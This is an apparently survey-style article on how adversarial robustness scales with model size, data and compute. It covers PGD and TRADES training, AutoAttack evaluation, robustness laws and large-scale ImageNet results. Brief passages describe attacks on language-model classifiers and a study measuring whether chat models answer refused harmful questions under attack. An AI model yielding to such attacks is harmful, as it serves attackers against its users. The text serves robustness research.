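# Scaling laws for adversarial robustness: model size, data and compute

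## Robust accuracy, clean accuracy and scaling laws

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to answer correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Neural networks that classify ordinary images almost perfectly can fail on altered copies that look identical to people, and networks that process text have the same weakness. Since about 2018, researchers have measured how robustness changes with model size, the amount of training data and compute.

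Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within stated limits. The robustness gap is the difference between the two.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed how to change each pixel to increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They then changed every pixel by the same tiny amount, each in the direction they had computed for it. The altered photograph, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), still looks like a panda to people, but the network labels it a gibbon.

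An attacker can alter a text by adding to it, leaving the original words unchanged. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned language models to separate spam from legitimate email and positive movie reviews from negative ones. Their attacks appended 10 or 25 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. On the movie reviews, one attack flipped nearly every correct answer of the smallest model, which has 7.6 million parameters. The team read a random sample of attacked texts to confirm that the correct labels had not changed.

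### Threat models and norms

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and know. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how the output responds to each part of the input. In a black-box threat model, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

For images, the permitted change usually has a maximum size, the perturbation radius ε. The change, δ, is a list with one number for each color value in the picture. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of its largest entry, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every color value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, and the attacker can make a few large ones or many small ones.

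*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the limits on ε that most image studies now use. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Color values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

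The two CIFAR-10 limits differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them changes each by only about 2.3/255. The radii are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes, and later work tested this assumption on human viewers. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

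### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct answer. Adversarial training does the same on inputs that the trainer has first attacked, using the network as it currently stands. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

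min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed changes and E for the average over the data. The attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes (the outer minimum).

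Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the allowed set around the image. A forward and a backward pass through the network give the gradient of the loss at that point, and each color value moves by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection then moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and the process repeats from the new point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each, enough to move a color value most of the way across its allowed 16-level range.

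After the last step of the attack, the trainer updates the parameters with the gradient at the attacked image, as if that image were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. Common networks are not smooth, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

A single-step search needs less computation but did not work at this radius. The networks learned to fit the narrow set of changes that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD. The multi-step search seemed more dependable. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, their wide network reached 95.2% on clean images.

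Robustness had therefore cost clean accuracy as well as computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that exchange explicit by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across. It equals the robustness gap in percentage points. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

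L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term doesn't use the label y, so it also works on unlabeled images. The weight β controls the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 in a series of CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

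### Why ten attack steps cost so much

Recent CIFAR-10 work commonly uses ten attack steps for every training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes two, because its backward pass computes a gradient only for the image, not the parameters.

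Ten attack steps thus take 20 units, and TRADES needs one more forward pass to obtain the clean output for comparison. The loss uses both the clean and the attacked image, so it requires two forward passes and a double-sized backward pass, which add six units. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of ordinary training. By the same arithmetic, training takes seven times the ordinary compute with a seven-step attack and three times with a one-step attack.

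Researchers usually measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations performed. At a fixed FLOP budget and network size, adversarial training with ten attack steps allows only a ninth as many training steps as standard training. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that using TRADES instead of the plain min-max loss added about 30% to training FLOPs with one attack step, but only 8% with ten.

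### How robustness is measured

A model is robust on an input only if it answers correctly for every allowed change to that input. Checking this exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so in practice it is infeasible for large ones. Researchers therefore find upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each success proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a better search might succeed where the attack failed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. Certificates give a lower bound, because the proof technique may fail on inputs that are in fact safe. Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 clean images correctly. If the best known attack breaks 30 of those 85 and certificates cover another 40, the model's robust accuracy on the 100 images is between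 40% and 55%.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function. The fixed step size often left the search stuck at a mediocre point. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the search with no direction to follow. To demonstrate this, they divided the raw output scores of a published CIFAR-10 defense by a constant, which made the attack much more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

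Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that still works when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer. The fourth is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

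The RobustBench leaderboard (Croce et al.) ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any lower accuracy found with another attack. It excludes three kinds of defense that tend to hinder the search for adversarial examples without making the model more robust: networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimization on each input. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarizes the 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four main tracks as of mid-2026. The last column below is the difference between the two averages.

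| Dataset and threat model | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 34.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 26.4 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the same test images, but the average gap is more than twice as large under the ℓ∞ limit as under the ℓ2 limit, so results from different threat models should not be plotted on the same curve.

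Studies of language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs handled correctly before the attack that the model handles wrongly afterward. Howe and colleagues leave out inputs that the model already got wrong, because those mistakes could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. For a classifier, the attack success rate is the gap between clean and robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Chat models need a different test of success, since no simple program can check whether a free-form reply is a refusal. For these models, Howe and colleagues took harmful questions that the chat model had refused and used a second language model to judge whether it answered them under attack.

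### Scaling laws and their exponents

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. The common form, which Bartoldson and colleagues carried over from language modeling to adversarial training, is a sum of power laws and a constant:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E, the irreducible term, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

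The scaling exponents α and β determine how fast the terms shrink. If α is 0.5, making the model ten times larger cuts the model-size term by a factor of about 3.2, and halving the term takes four times the parameters. If α is 0.1, the same increase cuts it by a factor of about 1.26, and halving it takes 1,024 times the parameters.

When E is zero and only one quantity varies, the law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, with a slope equal to minus the exponent. When E is positive, the curve flattens as the loss approaches E. For example, if the loss is 1.0, half of it irreducible, and the exponent is 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in scale lowers the loss to 0.55, and the next lowers it only to 0.505. A slow power law and a faster one approaching a floor can look much alike over the measured range, which makes forecasting difficult.

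The exponent also depends on what the formula predicts. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted robust accuracy, rather than loss, as C × FLOPs^α, where C is a constant, so a larger exponent in their law means that accuracy rises faster. With any positive exponent, their formula eventually predicts accuracy above 100%, which limits how far one can extrapolate it.

### Three ways to state the gap

Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute, and clean accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 to 35 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates grows. Clean error falls from 10% to 5% and robust error from 50% to 40%, so the model goes from making five times as many errors under attack as on clean inputs to making eight times as many.

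We can also state the gap as a difference in scaling exponents. If both error rates follow power laws with no floor, they fall with exponents of about 0.30 for clean error and about 0.10 for robust error, a difference of 0.20. Continuing the same invented trend gives the following figures.

| Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Robust error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
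| 1× | 90% | 50% | 40 | 5 |
| 10× | 95% | 60% | 35 | 8 |
| 100× | 97.5% | 68% | 29.5 | 12.8 |
| 1,000× | 98.75% | 74.4% | 24.4 | 20.5 |

Whether the gap closes therefore depends on how it is measured. For the same model, the gap in points shrinks toward zero while the ratio of robust to clean error grows without limit. The gap in points measures the share of inputs an attacker can turn from right to wrong. The ratio measures how many times higher the error rate is under attack, which matters more to someone who already relies on a low clean error rate. With the exponents in this example, robust error needs about ten tenfold increases in compute to reach 5%, which clean error reached after one. If robust error had a floor because a tenth of attacked images could never be classified correctly, the gap would settle near 10 points even as clean error vanished.

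Measuring the gap in points also has a weakness, because a model can narrow the gap by getting worse on clean inputs. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has no gap. In the TRADES runs of Zhang and colleagues, the gap fell from 64.8 to 31.1 points as β rose, and almost 10 points of that drop came from lost clean accuracy.

The choice of baseline for clean accuracy therefore matters. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, a gap of 18.3 points. The gap grows to 24.2 points when its robust accuracy is compared with the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier.

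## The view that scale closes the gap

Some researchers attribute the robustness gap to a lack of scale. They think classification under attack is a harder version of ordinary classification that needs larger networks, more images and more compute, and they expect the gap to shrink as these grow. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that robust networks might already be within reach, and they expected larger networks to do better. Wang, Li and colleagues made the same case in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), with a billion-parameter network and more than a billion images.

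### Why a robust boundary takes a larger network

A classifier's decision boundary is the border between the regions of image space that it assigns to different classes. A simple boundary may be enough to classify the training images correctly, because it only has to pass between points. To resist an ℓ∞ attack, the boundary must also stay outside a cube around each point, with faces at distance ε from the point. A simple boundary that separates the points will often cut through the corners of these cubes, and the images in the cut-off corners are adversarial examples. A boundary that avoids all the corners needs many more bends, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

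Mądry and colleagues tested this argument first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They began with a tiny convolutional network, doubled its size four times, and trained each version on clean images, on one-step attacks and on PGD attacks. The smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but with PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

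One comparison on CIFAR-10 used a residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and a version of the same network ten times wider.

| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1× | 92.7% | 0.8% | 91.9 |
| Clean images | 10× | 95.2% | 3.5% | 91.7 |
| One-step attacks | 1× | 87.4% | 0.0% | 87.4 |
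| One-step attacks | 10× | 90.3% | 0.0% | 90.3 |
| PGD attacks | 1× | 79.4% | 43.7% | 35.7 |
| PGD attacks | 10× | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 |

Extra width did almost nothing for the robustness of networks trained on clean images. With PGD training, extra width cut the loss on attacked training images from 1.11 to 0.02, so the narrow network had lacked the capacity to fit them. The wide network's near-perfect fit carried over poorly to new images, where robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points while clean accuracy rose by 7.9, widening the gap between the two. Lack of capacity was no longer the wide network's main problem, and later optimists turned to more data.

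### Deeper and wider convolutional networks

The next tests also used convolutional networks, all small by current standards. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) varied network depth on ImageNet. Their baseline was ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, which reached 78.9% clean accuracy with ordinary training. For the depth experiment, they trained only on attacked images, using a 30-step attack that could change each color value by up to 16 levels, and tested with 2,000 steps.

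Xie and Yuille found that more than doubling network depth, to 338 layers, raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 2.4 points but the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Clean accuracy leveled off after about 200 layers, while robust accuracy was still rising at 638. They concluded that networks then considered deep were still shallow for adversarial training.

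Depth also improved the robust networks' accuracy on clean images, which was 68.7% at 638 layers, 6.1 points higher than at 152. Clean accuracy under ordinary training had leveled off near 79%, so the loss from adversarial training shrank from about 16 points to about 11.

These scores are not comparable with later ImageNet results. The permitted change was four times today's standard, but the attack had to push each image toward one wrong class, picked at random from the 1,000, and most of those classes look nothing like the true one. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) note in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* that an attack free to cause any error is harder to defend against, even at the smaller radius of 4/255.

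The training recipe mattered far more than depth in this study. ResNet-152 reached 20.9% robust accuracy when trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. Xie and Yuille traced most of the difference to batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images produce different averages, and a single set suited neither. Keeping separate averages for each kind raised the mixed recipe's robust accuracy to 38.3%.

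*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied both the depth and width of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The smallest had 28 layers, ten times the base width and 36 million parameters, and the largest had 70 layers, sixteen times the base width and 267 million parameters. When trained with extra unlabeled photographs, the smallest network reached 62.8% robust and 89.5% clean accuracy, and the largest reached 65.9% and 91.1%. The sevenfold increase in parameters narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy from 26.7 to 25.2 points, but the ratio of robust to clean error rose from 3.5 to 3.8.

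Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how to divide a budget between depth and width. They found that a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3 worked best and used it as a rule for enlarging both together. They also redesigned the residual block, the network's repeating unit, and gained about 3 points of robust accuracy across several datasets, attacks and network sizes. Gowal and colleagues had gained roughly as much from seven times the parameters, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing two networks that also differ in design.

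### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke formalized the capacity argument in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's Lipschitz constant is 2, moving an image by a distance r changes the output by at most 2r. A network with a small constant is robust to small changes if its outputs for different classes are far enough apart.

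The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from a d-dimensional distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres have this property, and so do the components of the mixtures that the theorem allows.
- The labels contain some noise that no function of the input can predict.
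- The network has p parameters of bounded size, and small changes to them change its outputs only slightly.
- The network fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so it has memorized part of the noise.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, every such network f satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ c · √(n·d / p)

where c depends on how far the fit goes below the noise level, and logarithmic factors are left out. About n parameters are enough to memorize n labels. To memorize them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d, a network needs about n·d parameters, or d times as many.

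The proof is a counting argument. If a smooth function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before the data are drawn, isoperimetry implies that its values barely vary across the inputs. The probability that they track the random noise in n labels is therefore tiny, on the order of exp(−n·d/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For even one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about n·d/L², which rearranges into the bound.

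Optimists use the law to explain why networks that are easily large enough for clean accuracy could still be too small for robustness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 color values each, so n·d is about 154 million. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, usually used at 224 × 224 pixels, so n·d is about 190 billion. Bubeck and Sellke noted that the relevant dimension is probably lower than the number of color values, because real images vary in far fewer independent ways. That would reduce the requirement, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

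However, the law gives only a necessary condition. It rules out smooth memorization by small networks, but it doesn't imply that training will find a smooth solution in a large one. The largest network of Gowal and colleagues has 267 million parameters, more than n·d for CIFAR-10 even by the raw count, yet its robust accuracy without extra images was 57.2%. The theorem also concerns the fit to training labels, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Because n appears in the bound, adding training data also raises the number of parameters required.

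### A bound for in-context learning

A more recent theorem links capacity to robustness for in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. *Bigger is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention on linear regression tasks. The prompt contains N input-output pairs generated by hidden weights, and the model predicts the output for a new input. After ideal training, the model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, which fits the weights while penalizing large ones.

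The attacker in this setting changes which tasks the model faces. It may replace the usual distribution of tasks with any other within a Wasserstein distance ρ, a measure of how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Zhang, Zhang and Liu bounded the expected error under the worst such replacement:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

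Here d is the dimension of the inputs and m is the size of each attention head, which represents the model's capacity. The second term comes from attacks that shift the average task, and it shrinks as the heads grow. The third comes from attacks that make the tasks more varied, and only more examples reduce it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu derived that, for a fixed tolerable increase in error, the largest safe ρ grows at least as fast as √m, so making the heads four times as large is enough to double it.

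In simulations with head sizes from 4 to 1,024, the safe radius grew with an exponent of 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Larger models also needed fewer extra examples to offset an attack, with the number per unit of ρ² falling from about 1,195 at a head size of 16 to about 675 at 256.

The guarantee covers much less than the title suggests. The researchers checked the main derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the dependence on m comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales with head size. The equivalence with ridge regression holds for linear attention, while real language models use nonlinear attention. The attack also has little in common with altering pixels or appending tokens.

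Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels of some prompt examples and recorded the largest fraction they could flip while accuracy stayed above 70%. In one family, this fraction rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion, but was slightly lower at 7 billion. Models that scored below 70% without any flips had almost no robustness at any size.

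These fractions are hard to interpret as robust learning. When half the labels in a two-class task are wrong, the labels carry no information on average. A model that still answers 70% of questions correctly must be using what it learned in pretraining, and larger models generally learn more during pretraining. The researchers raise this possibility for their movie-review task, but they consider their safety task a real test of learning from examples.

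### Adversarial training on a billion images

The best empirical support for the optimistic view comes from the vision transformers of Wang and colleagues. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Before this work, the largest robust ImageNet models had about 200 million parameters and had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, scaled training up to 1 billion parameters and to DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

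Model size already seemed to help among the earlier networks. The comparison compiled by Wang and colleagues includes two designs that each have a base version with about 90 million parameters and a large version with about 200 million, trained on the same number of images with the same number of attack steps. The large versions had 2.7 and 3.4 points more robust accuracy and 2.0 and 2.7 points more clean accuracy, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank slightly in both cases, from about 20 points to about 19.5. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small architectural changes also significantly affected robustness, above all using convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches.

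#### How the method saves compute

AdvXL splits training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more. In the first stage, the network trains on small images, usually 112 × 112 pixels, against a one-step attack. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter as many patches and cuts the compute to about a quarter. In the second stage, the network trains on far fewer images, at 224 × 224 pixels, against a three-step attack.

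Wang and colleagues tested each of their ways of reducing compute on ViT-B/16, their smallest transformer. Using small images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% and clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0%. Using three attack steps instead of one in that stage doubled the compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

One-step training had failed on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet radius is half as large. Mądry and colleagues had already observed that one-step attacks work reasonably well at small radii. AdvXL also finishes with a multi-step attack.

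Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used the captions as the training signal. They encoded the captions with a frozen text encoder from a model trained to match images with captions. The image network learned to give each attacked image a representation close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training their largest model with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. Even with this reduction, training used 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 12 times as much as the previous best model.

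#### The gap by three measures

The table shows the runs in which Wang and colleagues varied the model, data and training length. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images, and LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned web images. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

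| Model | Largest training set | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Robust error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 | 1.76 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 | 1.80 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% | 21.6 | 1.92 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 19.7 | 1.81 |
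| ViT-L/16, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 | 1.83 |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 18.5 | 1.88 |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | LAION-400M | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3 | 1.94 |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | DataComp-1B | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1 | 1.90 |

The gap shrinks from 20.5 points in the first row to 15.1 in the last. Clean accuracy rises by more than 10 points, so none of the narrowing comes from worse performance on clean images. However, the ratio of robust error to clean error rises from 1.76 to 1.90. A straight line fitted to all eight runs on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of about 0.11 for clean error and 0.09 for robust error, so robust error falls slightly more slowly in relative terms.

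Larger models needed larger datasets to benefit. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. It also widened the gap, much as extra width had in the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment. On ImageNet-21K, the same move added 2.2 points. Changing the dataset while keeping the model and the number of training images seen fixed added 1.4 points.

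The final models went through another short training stage at 336 × 336 pixels, and Wang and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. The largest, ViT-g/14, has 1.01 billion parameters and reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. The previous best, a transformer called Swin-L with 197 million parameters, reached 78.9% and 59.6%.

Between these two models, the gap between clean and robust accuracy falls from 19.3 to 12.9 points, and the ratio of robust to clean error falls from 1.91 to 1.80. Over a twelvefold increase in compute, clean error falls with an exponent of about 0.11 and robust error with an exponent of about 0.13. The model trained with more compute also had a different architecture and a more efficient training method, so the comparison can't show the effect of compute alone. Comparing ViT-g with ViT-H isolates scale better, because both were trained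 on the same data in the same way. ViT-g used 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H and had the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher.

Scaling also helped against kinds of attack absent from training. The networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet ViT-g kept 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 limit of 75 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The previous best results for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were 56.2% and 33.8%. An optimist can take this as a sign that large models learn something more general than resistance to one attack, although the gap under the ℓ1 limit is still 37 points.

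### Results since AdvXL

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They scaled up both the model and a set of generated training images, an approach that had previously brought only limited gains on ImageNet. The training loss began to oscillate, and the networks overfitted to the training attacks until the team changed its training strategy.

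The later result is about half a point above ViT-g's score, which would be 27 images on the usual test of 5,000. By comparison, AdvXL improved on its predecessor by 11.4 points. The later result strengthens the case that scale closes the gap mainly by showing that generated images can support this level of robustness, which matters if real images run short.

### What the optimistic case still needs

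On ImageNet, no experiment has yet isolated the effect of scale. The largest AdvXL runs changed the model, dataset and training length together, and also differed in image size and attack steps. Testing the optimistic forecast would require varying model size and data separately under one recipe, over a range wide enough to tell a steady power law from a flattening curve. Wang and colleagues saw no saturation up to their largest run, but eight runs are too few to rule out a floor.

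Suppose the trend in those runs continued without one. Halving the robust error of the last run in the table, from about 32% to 16%, would take roughly 2,000 times its compute, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is a lot of compute for an image classifier, but only about a fiftieth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs that Meta reported for training its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Clean accuracy would be about 93%, and the gap would narrow to about 9 points. But even on this favorable forecast, the ratio of robust to clean error would rise to 2.2.

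Such a run would also need far more images. DataComp-1B was already selected from 12.8 billion candidates, and many of the rest are of lower quality. Generated images could make up the difference, but Pan, Tang and colleagues ask in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether these images resemble the test images so closely that benchmark scores overstate the progress of models trained on them.

A ceiling on robust accuracy would change the forecast more than any shortage of images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws on CIFAR-10 that predict robust accuracy will rise slowly and then level off at about 90%. If ImageNet has a similar limit, the straight-line trend in the AdvXL runs will flatten before the gap closes.

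## The view that scale buys too little robustness

Pessimists about scale accept that robust accuracy rises with compute, but they think it rises too slowly to close the gap. Some also argue that extra compute doesn't remove some of the gap's causes. The main measurement supporting the pessimists comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, who tried in 2023 to estimate how much longer compute could keep improving robustness.

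### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and varied six things:

- network size, with four versions from 36 million to 266 million parameters
- the loss, either the plain min-max loss or TRADES
- the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), either ReLU or the costlier GELU
- the number of attack steps per training step: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10
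- training length, either 100 passes through the data (epochs) or 400 with a running average of the parameters
- the training images, either CIFAR-10 alone or CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images

They trained one network for each of the 320 combinations of these options. The work took more than 10,000 GPU hours, and compute per run varied about a hundredfold.

To estimate the best that each amount of compute could buy, they divided the compute range into 19 equal bins and kept only the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each. They then fitted a power law to these best runs:

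robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

The fit accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among the best runs (R² = 0.76). Its constant depends on the unit of compute, and the proportional gain in accuracy from extra compute depends only on the exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, would take 1.5^100, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷, times the compute. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

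The researchers also trained a separate model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training options. It predicted unseen runs well and relied most on the use of generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and the averaging of parameters made a large difference without generated images but mattered less with them, while network size mattered more. Robust accuracy also rose faster with compute when training included generated images.

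### How far the fit can be trusted

The published exponent α has only one significant digit, so the fitted value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015. The extrapolation raises 1.5 to the power 1/α, so small differences in α change the result enormously.

| Exponent | 60% robust accuracy after 10× compute | Compute needed to go from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60.7% | 2 × 10³⁵ times |
| 0.01 | 61.4% | 4 × 10¹⁷ times |
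| 0.015 | 62.1% | 5 × 10¹¹ times |
| 0.022 | 63.1% | 10⁸ times |

The last row reflects a failed reproduction. One of the 320 combinations used the same recipe as a network with a published robust accuracy of 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues' version reached only 59.92%, and their best network reached 60.14%. This 3.66-point shortfall is larger than the effect they were measuring, since accuracy along the fitted curve rises by only about 2.7 points over the whole hundredfold range. If only the runs that used the most compute fell short, and the curve should end at 63.58%, the exponent would be about 0.022. If every run fell short by the same amount, the exponent would barely change.

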